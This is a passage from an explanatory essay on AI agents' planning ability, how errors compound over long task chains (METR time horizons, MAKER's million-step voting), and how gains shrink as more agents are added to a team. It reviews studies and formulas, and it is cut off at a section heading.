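GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out four months apart in 2025. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement in planning between them probably comes from training for problems that require reasoning, which fits the theory about written steps. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, so the claim that language models can't plan is out of date.

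The results vary widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But Gemini solved only 16 of the 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the towers, as in Bylander's easy case. Some of the success therefore comes from using a good method for a familiar type of problem, which avoids most of the search.

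Replacing the names in a planning task with random ones tests how much a model depends on familiarity. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with random names, although it wrote far more reasoning to solve the rest. It recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, but it also did nearly as well as before on the other four. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues found a bigger effect on Blocksworld, where success fell from 67.5% to 40% when they replaced all the names. Their model still attempted a plan every time, but more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions that weren't possible at that point.

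Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plans for taking blocks from many towers to build a new one. Gemini produced some shortest plans for towers of more than 100 blocks before it began to fail often, while the planner LAMA had difficulty at about 25. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit.

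The researchers designed these problems so that each original tower contained only one required block. A planner could clear each tower separately, and a simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan. In a harder version, each tower contained two required blocks. Gemini still found valid plans for about 58% of the problems, the same as before, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. So the model handled many independent pieces well but planned less efficiently when the pieces interacted, as Simon's account of near-decomposability would predict.

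Classical planners still typically solve a task in seconds on one processor core, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy. An assembled system can use both. In one set-up in *SokoBench* (2026), a model writes a formal description of a Sokoban puzzle and calls a classical planner to solve it, although this was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), a model writes programs that each solve many problems in the same domain, and these programs are competitive with classical planners on easy domains.

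### Proposing plans and checking them

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a different division of labour, which they call LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes complete plans, and separate verifiers, which they call critics, decide whether to accept them:

1. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Hard critics check whether the plan is correct. One might be VAL, which simulates every action and confirms that its preconditions hold. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style.
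3. If a hard critic rejects the plan, the scaffold combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
4. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a plan or the system has used up its allowed number of rounds.

A critic is sound if it never accepts an incorrect plan. With sound critics for every requirement, the system never returns an incorrect plan, however unreliable the model is. But it may return nothing, because the model may never propose a correct plan. It also can't prove that a problem has no solution.

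With VAL as the critic, success on Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds but reached only about 10% on the version with obscured names. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested up to ten rounds on everyday scheduling. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
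|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries with budgets and bookings | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

If each proposal had the same independent chance p of being right, at least one of k proposals would be right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten blind attempts by GPT-4o would then solve about 29% of the trip problems. It reached 40% with criticisms, so they probably helped, perhaps partly by correcting the format of its answers. For Claude, the formula gives 99%, but it reached only 47%, evidently because it kept failing on the same problems. With ten cities, the loop raised Claude's score only from 8 to 15 out of 200.

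The loop therefore makes a large search manageable only if the model's proposals are already close to a solution. Informative criticism also helps, because a bare rejection rules out only one of the b^d possible plans, while a message that there is no flight from Rome to Oslo on Tuesday rules out every plan that uses such a flight. Better models make better proposals, but checking is still useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost a third of the tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' test, and VAL can identify every invalid plan before anyone acts on it.

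Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a model can't serve as its own hard critic. In their earlier graph-colouring experiments, GPT-4 failed to recognise correct solutions it had found and replaced them with wrong ones. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports better results from self-critique on planning problems. But a model's review of its own plan can't guarantee that the plan is correct, because the model can repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error.

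For many real tasks, nobody has a complete checker. Someone has to write down the rules, though models can help. In work by Gundawar and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo wrote critics that worked as well as the existing ones after minor corrections. A checker covers only the rules it contains, so an itinerary can satisfy every constraint on flights and budget and still be useless to a traveller whose wheelchair doesn't fit through the hotel door. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that in NASA mission planning, the human and automated critics can at best report no objections. For a business plan, no program can check in advance whether customers will buy the product.

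## Long chains of steps: how errors add up and are corrected

Even with a correct plan, an agent can go wrong at any step. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps all succeed with probability p^n. The watchmaker Tempus in Simon's story had the same problem.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
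|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used an argument of this kind in a 2023 debate, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The argument assumes that mistakes are independent, that every step is equally risky, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If mistakes cluster in a few attempts, more attempts succeed than p^n predicts, while fewer succeed if later steps are riskier than early ones. If the agent can find and repair its mistakes, p^n may greatly underestimate the success rate.

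Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to make a more hopeful point. The number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. For a 50% chance, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each of these gains in accuracy is less than one percentage point and would barely show on a test of short questions, but it makes the chain ten times longer.

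### A half-life in human minutes

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures a task by the minutes a skilled person needs for it, and proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task. If an agent's time horizon h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). Doubling the length therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

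The data came from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and tested AI models on the same tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took people 59 minutes and an 80% chance of completing tasks that took them 15 minutes.

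Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes. The measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. Ord's curve fitted the results of six agents about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, although the fits were only compared by eye.

People's success declined more slowly. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts 6% success at six hours and 0.4% at twelve. More than 20% still succeeded on the longest tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% for twelve hours, but it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, whereas a constant failure rate means squaring it.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The people tested also differed in ability, which alone would make the combined curve decline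 more slowly.

### Horizons of 27 hours

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

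If the failure rate is constant, an agent with a 27-hour horizon, meaning it completes half of the tasks of that length, has an 80% chance of success on tasks of 27 × 0.322 = 8.7 hours. For a 99% chance, the multiplier is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 0.0145, which limits tasks to about 23 minutes.

The growth trend is better established than any single horizon. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to include the uncertainty in human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the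 human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Horizons also depend on the type of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't show that AI can do a day or more of open-ended work.

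### Is the failure rate really constant?

Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve in 2026. In one form, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where h is the task length at which the chance is 50%. If κ is 1, this is Ord's model, and if κ is below 1, the failure rate declines as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord found this convincing and now thinks agents' failure rates probably decline.

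The table applies these values to a 27-hour horizon.

| Chance of success | Constant rate (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 25% | 54 hours | 58 hours | 86 hours |

A declining failure rate means that more of the failures come early, which makes success on very long tasks more likely but 99% reliability harder to achieve. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord adds that the data hardly constrain the 99% horizon. Hamilton's curve and METR's give estimates of it that differ by a factor of 20.

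The decline in the failure rate may also be an illusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 99% chance of success per hour, and the other half are hard, with a 50% chance. The average success rate on one-hour tasks is then 74.5%. If every task had a 74.5% chance of success per hour, the agent would complete only 5% of ten-hour tasks. It actually completes 45%, because it still succeeds on 90% of the easy ones. The failure rate per hour therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant for each task.

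Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from a mixture of tasks whose failure rates rise as each task goes on.

Repeated runs help show how much difficulty varies between tasks, because if it varies a lot, an agent should fail repeatedly on the same ones. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs to account for this variation, the failure rate seemed to rise during a task for all five leading models in the older data. In the newer data, it seemed to rise for three of the five models that could be analysed with the strictest version of the method. This is the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion, but it relies on several assumptions, including that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than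 a one-hour task.

That assumption failed when Zhao tested it on a much simpler problem. The model started from a number, multiplied it by the first entry in one list, added the first entry in another, and continued down both lists. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 results right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell by about 31 percentage points when the task had 96. Much of the drop in both models came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

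When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to that of a short task. In practice, somebody would need to verify that value first. Saving and checking intermediate results provides such verified values.

A constant failure rate is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for lengths near the measured horizon. It explains little about the mechanism and is not a sound basis for predicting 99% reliability.

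### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure how reliably a model carries out a long chain of steps when it already has the plan. The task requires no outside knowledge, and a short program could do it perfectly. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

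All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without writing out its reasoning. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task needed no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

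Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which could be due to the growing context, the mistakes in it, or both. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even though they were scored only on whether the latest addition was right.

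Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They say it happens because a model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. If so, p^n is too high for such a model, because its first mistake makes the next more likely. Making the model larger didn't reduce self-conditioning.

Training models to reason before answering prevented earlier errors from affecting later answers. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each turn from scratch, without referring to their previous answers. Removing old turns from the context also reduced the effect in models that didn't reason, so a scaffold can provide some of the same protection.

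The researchers also measured how many words a model could process in one turn and still give the correct total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, GPT-5 would be 99.99% accurate per step and Gemini 99.81%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would make the chain 18 times longer.

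These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues point out that real work involves actions of differing difficulty and may have several correct plans, and that their score gives no credit for catching and fixing a mistake. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks.

### A million steps without an error

Engineers usually handle unreliable parts by adding redundancy. Phone networks and memory chips lose individual bits all the time, but extra bits let the equipment restore them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

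Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. The scaffold makes a fresh call to a model. The prompt contains the rules, the procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of every disk.
2. The model outputs one move and the position that results from it.
3. The scaffold discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Both are signs of confusion. In responses longer than about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten.
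4. Each remaining answer counts as a vote. The scaffold keeps making calls until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and a required lead of three votes. The error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. Each call starts with a clean context, so neither a long history nor old mistakes that the voting has removed can affect it.

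Suppose only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins then contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the right and wrong votes produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and this sequence is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 99%, each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. With a lead of four, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in 96 million per step, so a million-step task succeeds about 99% of the time. A chain 99 times longer needs a lead only one vote larger for the same overall reliability, so the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

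On average, each vote increases the lead of the right answer by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so a decision takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. The whole task takes about n × k/(2p − 1) calls, and since k grows with ln n, the number of calls grows in proportion to n ln n. For a 90% chance of success with p at 99%, a million steps need a lead of four and about 4.1 million calls. A billion steps need a lead of five and about 5.1 billion calls, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a quarter more calls per step.

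The size of the pieces matters much more. If each call produces m steps, the whole answer is right with probability p^m, and the computation needed per step grows roughly as 1/p^(m − 1). At 99% accuracy per step, pieces of ten steps need about 9% more computation than single steps, pieces of 100 need 2.7 times as much, and pieces of 1,000 need about 23,000 times as much. This probably helps explain why majority voting lengthened the chain only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' single-turn tests, where each vote was the total of a long series of additions. Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves, but the formula suggests that somewhat larger pieces would often be practical.

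So compounding error alone doesn't rule out very long tasks, even for a weak model. However, much about the puzzle was known or specified in advance. The prompt gave the complete procedure, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The researchers had also defined what counts as a step. For each call, the model needs only the previous move and the positions of the 20 disks, which fit on one line. Correct answers to the same step are always identical, so a program can count votes by exact comparison. Because the correct solution was known, the researchers could measure each model's error rate on sample steps before choosing a model and a value for k.

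Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes working out the procedure, and they note that a program could solve the puzzle. In a preliminary experiment, agents divided multiplication problems into smaller ones themselves and voted on both the divisions and the answers. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a step towards giving the agents less in advance, but arithmetic still has exact answers and well-known ways of dividing a problem.

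### What correction needs

A correction method must first detect the mistake. MAKER does this by comparing votes, but a reliable verifier needs less computation. If the verifier catches every mistake, the agent can repeat each step until it passes, and n steps take about n/p attempts. At 90% accuracy per step, a million steps need about 1.1 million attempts, plus the checks. With a less reliable verifier, the chance of success again falls exponentially with n, but more slowly than p^n. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and the verifier misses 1% of those mistakes, about one step in 10,000 contains an undetected mistake. The agent then has a 50% chance of completing about 6,900 steps, compared with 69 without a verifier.

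METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically. Software agents can often run similar checks while they work, such as compilers and tests, which may be one reason their time horizons are so long.

Voting also fails when different attempts share the same mistake. In MAKER's run, the first two votes were both wrong at more steps than independent mistakes would produce, and one step took 18 votes to settle. Two of the wrong answers at that step came from reading the same list of disks from the wrong end, which made the bottom disk seem to be on top. Those two answers gave different resulting positions, which split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won.

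If a model prefers the wrong answer at some step, more votes only make the wrong decision more certain. If this happens at one step in 10,000, a chain of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of avoiding all such steps. In practice, repeated runs often fail at the same tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which the model succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs at a task, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, which should help when the cause is a quirk of one prompt or one model, but won't help if the task description itself is misleading.

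Finally, the system must be able to undo the mistake, or catch it before it takes effect. MAKER votes before each move, and a coding agent can restore an earlier version of its files. A payment or an email to a customer is much harder to take back, so a developer should put the strictest check just before these steps.

The financial report example can involve all of these difficulties. If C reads thousands as millions, the quarterly figures still add up, and ten more copies of C may well misread the same heading. Comparing the revenue with last year's would expose the error, because the company would seem to have grown a thousandfold. But this check has to happen before the user sends the report to investors.

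## Adding more agents: what is gained and how fast gains shrink

A developer who adds agents to a system can gain in three ways. Agents that work in parallel may finish sooner. Ten copies of C, for example, can read ten filings at once, although they may all misread the same heading. A larger team also makes more attempts at a hard problem, and one success may be enough. Finally, if the agents have different information or run on different models, one of them may know something the others don't. All three gains usually shrink as the team grows, but at very different rates.

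### Speed, and the work that can't be shared

Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes to report on an industry, spending 95 minutes reading filings and then five minutes writing. If 19 agents share the reading, they finish it in five minutes, and the whole job takes ten. With 95 agents, the job takes six minutes. But no team can finish in less than the five minutes that writing takes, so the speed-up can never exceed 100/5 = 20.

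If agents can share a fraction p of the work, N agents need (1 − p) + p/N of the time one agent needs. The speed-up is therefore 1/((1 − p) + p/N). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to predict how much faster a program will run on more processors. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Share of work that agents can divide | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
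|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |

The law overestimates the speedup from adding agents because it leaves out the time they spend on coordination. Suppose a job takes 1,000 minutes of work that divides perfectly, but every agent has to spend a minute with each of the others. A team of N then takes 1,000/N + (N − 1) minutes. Teams of 10 and 100 agents both take 109 minutes. The fastest team has about 32 agents and takes about 62 minutes.

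But the law is pessimistic in assuming a fixed amount of work. If the deadline is fixed instead, 100 agents can read 9,500 minutes' worth of filings in the time one agent takes to read 95 minutes' worth. Computer scientists call this version Gustafson's law. The larger gain depends on the part that can't be shared staying small, which is doubtful here because somebody still has to write a report covering a hundred times as much material.

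Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of the same model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 (*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026). Each team had to complete a coding project, such as a library of mathematical functions, made up of 20 subtasks. The share of the work that could be done in parallel, p, was about 0.9 in the parallel version, where 18 subtasks were independent of one another, 0.5 in the mixed version, where ten formed a chain, and 0.2 in the serial version, where 16 were interdependent.

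When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the speed-ups followed the order the law predicts, with parallel projects gaining the most and serial ones almost nothing. Even on the parallel projects, the typical speed-up was only 2.19, significantly below the law's limit, although the shortfall was not significant for Claude's teams alone.

Teams that chose their own subtasks did much worse than teams with assigned subtasks. Their median speed-up over all projects was 0.88, compared with 1.36, so a typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. They also failed a median of 19 tests, compared with four, partly because agents overwrote one another's files. Their one advantage was that agents spent less time waiting for a slow agent, because a faster one could pick up the unfinished work.

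Teams also used much more computation for little extra speed when the work couldn't be done in parallel. On serial projects, teams with assigned subtasks used, on average, 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast.

The study supports Amdahl's law as an upper limit on speed-up, but five agents are too few to test the maximum that the law predicts as more agents are added. With five agents, the predicted speed-up is 3.6 for work that is 90% parallel and 4.2 for work that is 95% parallel, while the maximums are 10 and 20. The researchers also specified in advance which subtasks depended on which, whereas an agent has to discover this on most real projects.

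Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of up to 32 agents on eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. They treat this as the most efficient size, but that is a strange definition of efficiency, because total tokens rose throughout, so eight agents used more than one. The more useful finding is that beyond about eight agents, total token use grew faster than the team.

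### More attempts at the same problem

The formula for repeated attempts at a plan, 1 − (1 − p)^N, also gives the chance that at least one of N independent agents solves a problem that each solves with probability p. If each agent has a 1% chance, 100 agents have about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. This gain requires a way to recognise the right answer, but no communication between the agents.

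In practice, attempts by copies of one model are far from independent. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave the same questions to up to 30 copies of each of 13 small open models. The table shows their averages, in percent.

| Questions | One agent is right | At least one of 30 is right |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34.3 | 54.4 |
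| School mathematics with larger numbers | 18.0 | 28.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 29.7 | 47.1 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 52.4 | 67.7 |
| School science | 83.1 | 88.4 |

If models had the same 34.3% chance of answering each school mathematics question correctly on every attempt, 30 attempts would almost always include a right answer. They actually included one for 54.4% of questions because, as in the planning tests, models kept failing on the same questions.

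Without a checker, even this gain mostly disappears. When the 30 agents voted, they were right barely more often than a single agent. As in MAKER, more votes help only if the model's most common answer is right.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own twice. In teams of five, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. But the gain was almost the same with one other agent (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). The prompts had asked for an answer before any explanation, so the researchers think much of the improvement came because revising gave the agents their first chance to reason.

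Averaging has a similar limit. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that when visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their guesses varied widely, but the median was within 0.8% of the true weight. The errors cancelled because people made different ones. If N guesses have a shared bias b and individual errors with variance σ², their average has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/N. A larger team reduces the second term but not the shared bias.

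For language models, the first term, shared bias, dominates. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked ten models for rough estimates of quantities in physics, geography and demographics, and shared bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error. A single agent came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 agents did so 33.4% of the time. At least one of the 30 was that close on 57.3% of the questions, but averaging doesn't select that agent's answer. Some reference answers were implausible, so the exact figures are uncertain.

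### How many independent agents a team is worth

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) describe this redundancy with a two-parameter law. They named it after Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that each person contributes less when working in a larger group.

The law starts from a standard formula in statistics. Suppose N agents give numerical answers with variance σ², and any two answers have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). The average of n independent answers has variance σ²/n. The effective team size is the n that makes these equal:

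N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective size of a team equals its actual size when ρ = 0 and is one agent when ρ = 1. Bertalanič and Fortuna then let the correlation depend on the team size N, as ρ = c × N^(−β), where c sets how strong the correlation is and β sets how fast it falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation stays constant and the effective size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but only about as fast as N^β. It grows in proportion to the team only if β is at least 1.

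Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on hard arithmetic problems show how much the parameters matter. When agents debated by reading one another's answers, c was 0.57 and β was about 0, so 30 agents were worth about 1.7 independent ones (30/(1 + 29 × 0.57)). When agents answered without communicating, c was 0.43 and β was 0.25. The correlation among 30 agents was therefore about 0.184 (0.43/30^0.25), and they were worth about 4.7 independent ones (30/(1 + 29 × 0.184)).

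| Agents in the team | Effective size with debate | Effective size without communication |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 (extrapolated) | 1.75 | 13 |

By this measure, 30 agents that debate are worth less than five that never communicate. Debate makes agents conform. In the simplest version of the theory, an agent in the minority adopts the majority's answer with some probability α for each majority agent it reads. After r rounds of reading k such agents, about (1 − α)^(kr) of the disagreement remains. If α is 0.2, 11% remains whether each agent reads ten others in one round or one other in each of ten rounds. This expression does not depend on the size of the team, which is why the ceiling appears.

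The law fitted all 44 combinations of model, task and type of communication that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried. Parameters estimated from teams of up to five predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of no more than 12%. A developer could therefore test a few agents to estimate the effective size of a larger team before paying for it.

A larger effective size doesn't always make a team more useful, because for most of their results Bertalanič and Fortuna measured it by how widely the answers spread. A team that splits evenly between two answers has an effective size of two, and a team that agrees has a size of one, whether its answer is right or wrong. With four options, the size can't exceed four. When the researchers counted only whether answers were right, the ceiling also applied to agents that didn't communicate. Much of the extra variety in the table consisted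 of different wrong answers.

Two control conditions indicate that, among copies of one model, the benefit of debate came almost entirely from taking a second look. Agents that reread only their own previous answer came within three percentage points of the accuracy of agents that debated. On the arithmetic problems, agents that saw other agents' answers to unrelated questions did about as well as agents that reread their own. Nearly all the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of other agents' arguments.

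### What different knowledge adds

In these experiments, only teams of different models got past the ceiling, because their mistakes were less alike. Such teams beat their best member only on some tasks. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, a mixed team of five small models beat each of its members at estimating quantities, where different biases partly cancel. On mathematics and knowledge questions, mixed teams did better than their average member but no better than their strongest, so a developer who knows which model is strongest could do as well by using it alone.

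Agents can also differ in what they have read. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes a test by Anthropic in which four agents had to reach a decision together. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that revealed the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17–36% of runs, and groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85%, while one agent with all the facts was nearly always right. It is therefore safer to give one agent all the evidence if it fits in one context window, and to divide it among a team mainly when it doesn't, as with the filings that A never reads.

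### The same computation, divided among agents

Many comparisons between teams and single agents give the team more computation, which may be the only reason it scores better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, avoided this by giving every system the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so a team had to divide its budget among its members.

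They tested 260 configurations, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on six benchmarks. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, planning in a crafting game, office work, software repair and work in a computer terminal. Each system had one of five architectures:

- one agent working alone
- independent agents, whose outputs the system merges at the end
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results
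- a decentralised team, in which agents send messages directly to one another
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and direct messages

The results ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%, relative to a single agent.

| Task | Architecture | Change from one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web research | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | Best of the four team designs | −39% |
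| Planning in a game | Independent | −70.0% |

These are relative changes. A gain of 80.8% would raise a score from 20% to about 36%, and a loss of 70% would lower a score from 50% to 15%.

The pattern fits Simon's account of near-decomposability. Different agents can examine different parts of a company's finances without knowing much about one another's work. In the planning game, each step changes what is possible at the next, so a team must use part of its budget to keep its members informed, which leaves each of them less for reasoning.

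Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict a system's score from its model's capability, the type of task and measures of coordination. Adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already scored more than about 45%. A strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. Teams also did worse on tasks with many tools, such as office work with 16 tools. Kim and colleagues attribute this to each agent having too few tokens to use the tools properly.

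If the 45% threshold holds up, it is a problem for the systems route, because better models will push more tasks above it. A team that helps with one generation of models may then reduce performance with the next. But the threshold is an estimate from six benchmarks with a fixed budget, so it may not hold in other settings. A team with a larger budget could still help on tasks above it.

In the study's logs of the agents' work, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. Centralised teams amplified them by a factor of 4.4, because the orchestrator could catch some mistakes before merging the results. These figures can't be multipliers for failed tasks, because an agent that fails 10% of the time would then become a team that fails 172% of the time. The error-amplification terms in the regression were also not statistically significant, unlike those for tools and for the single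 agent's score. Checking results before merging them is sensible for other reasons, but these figures are weak evidence of how much it improves the final answer.

The regression is only moderately accurate overall. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in scores held back from the fitting. It was better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations. These results support choosing a team to suit the structure of the task, but not relying on a formula to predict how well the team will do.

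### From one agent to 1,024

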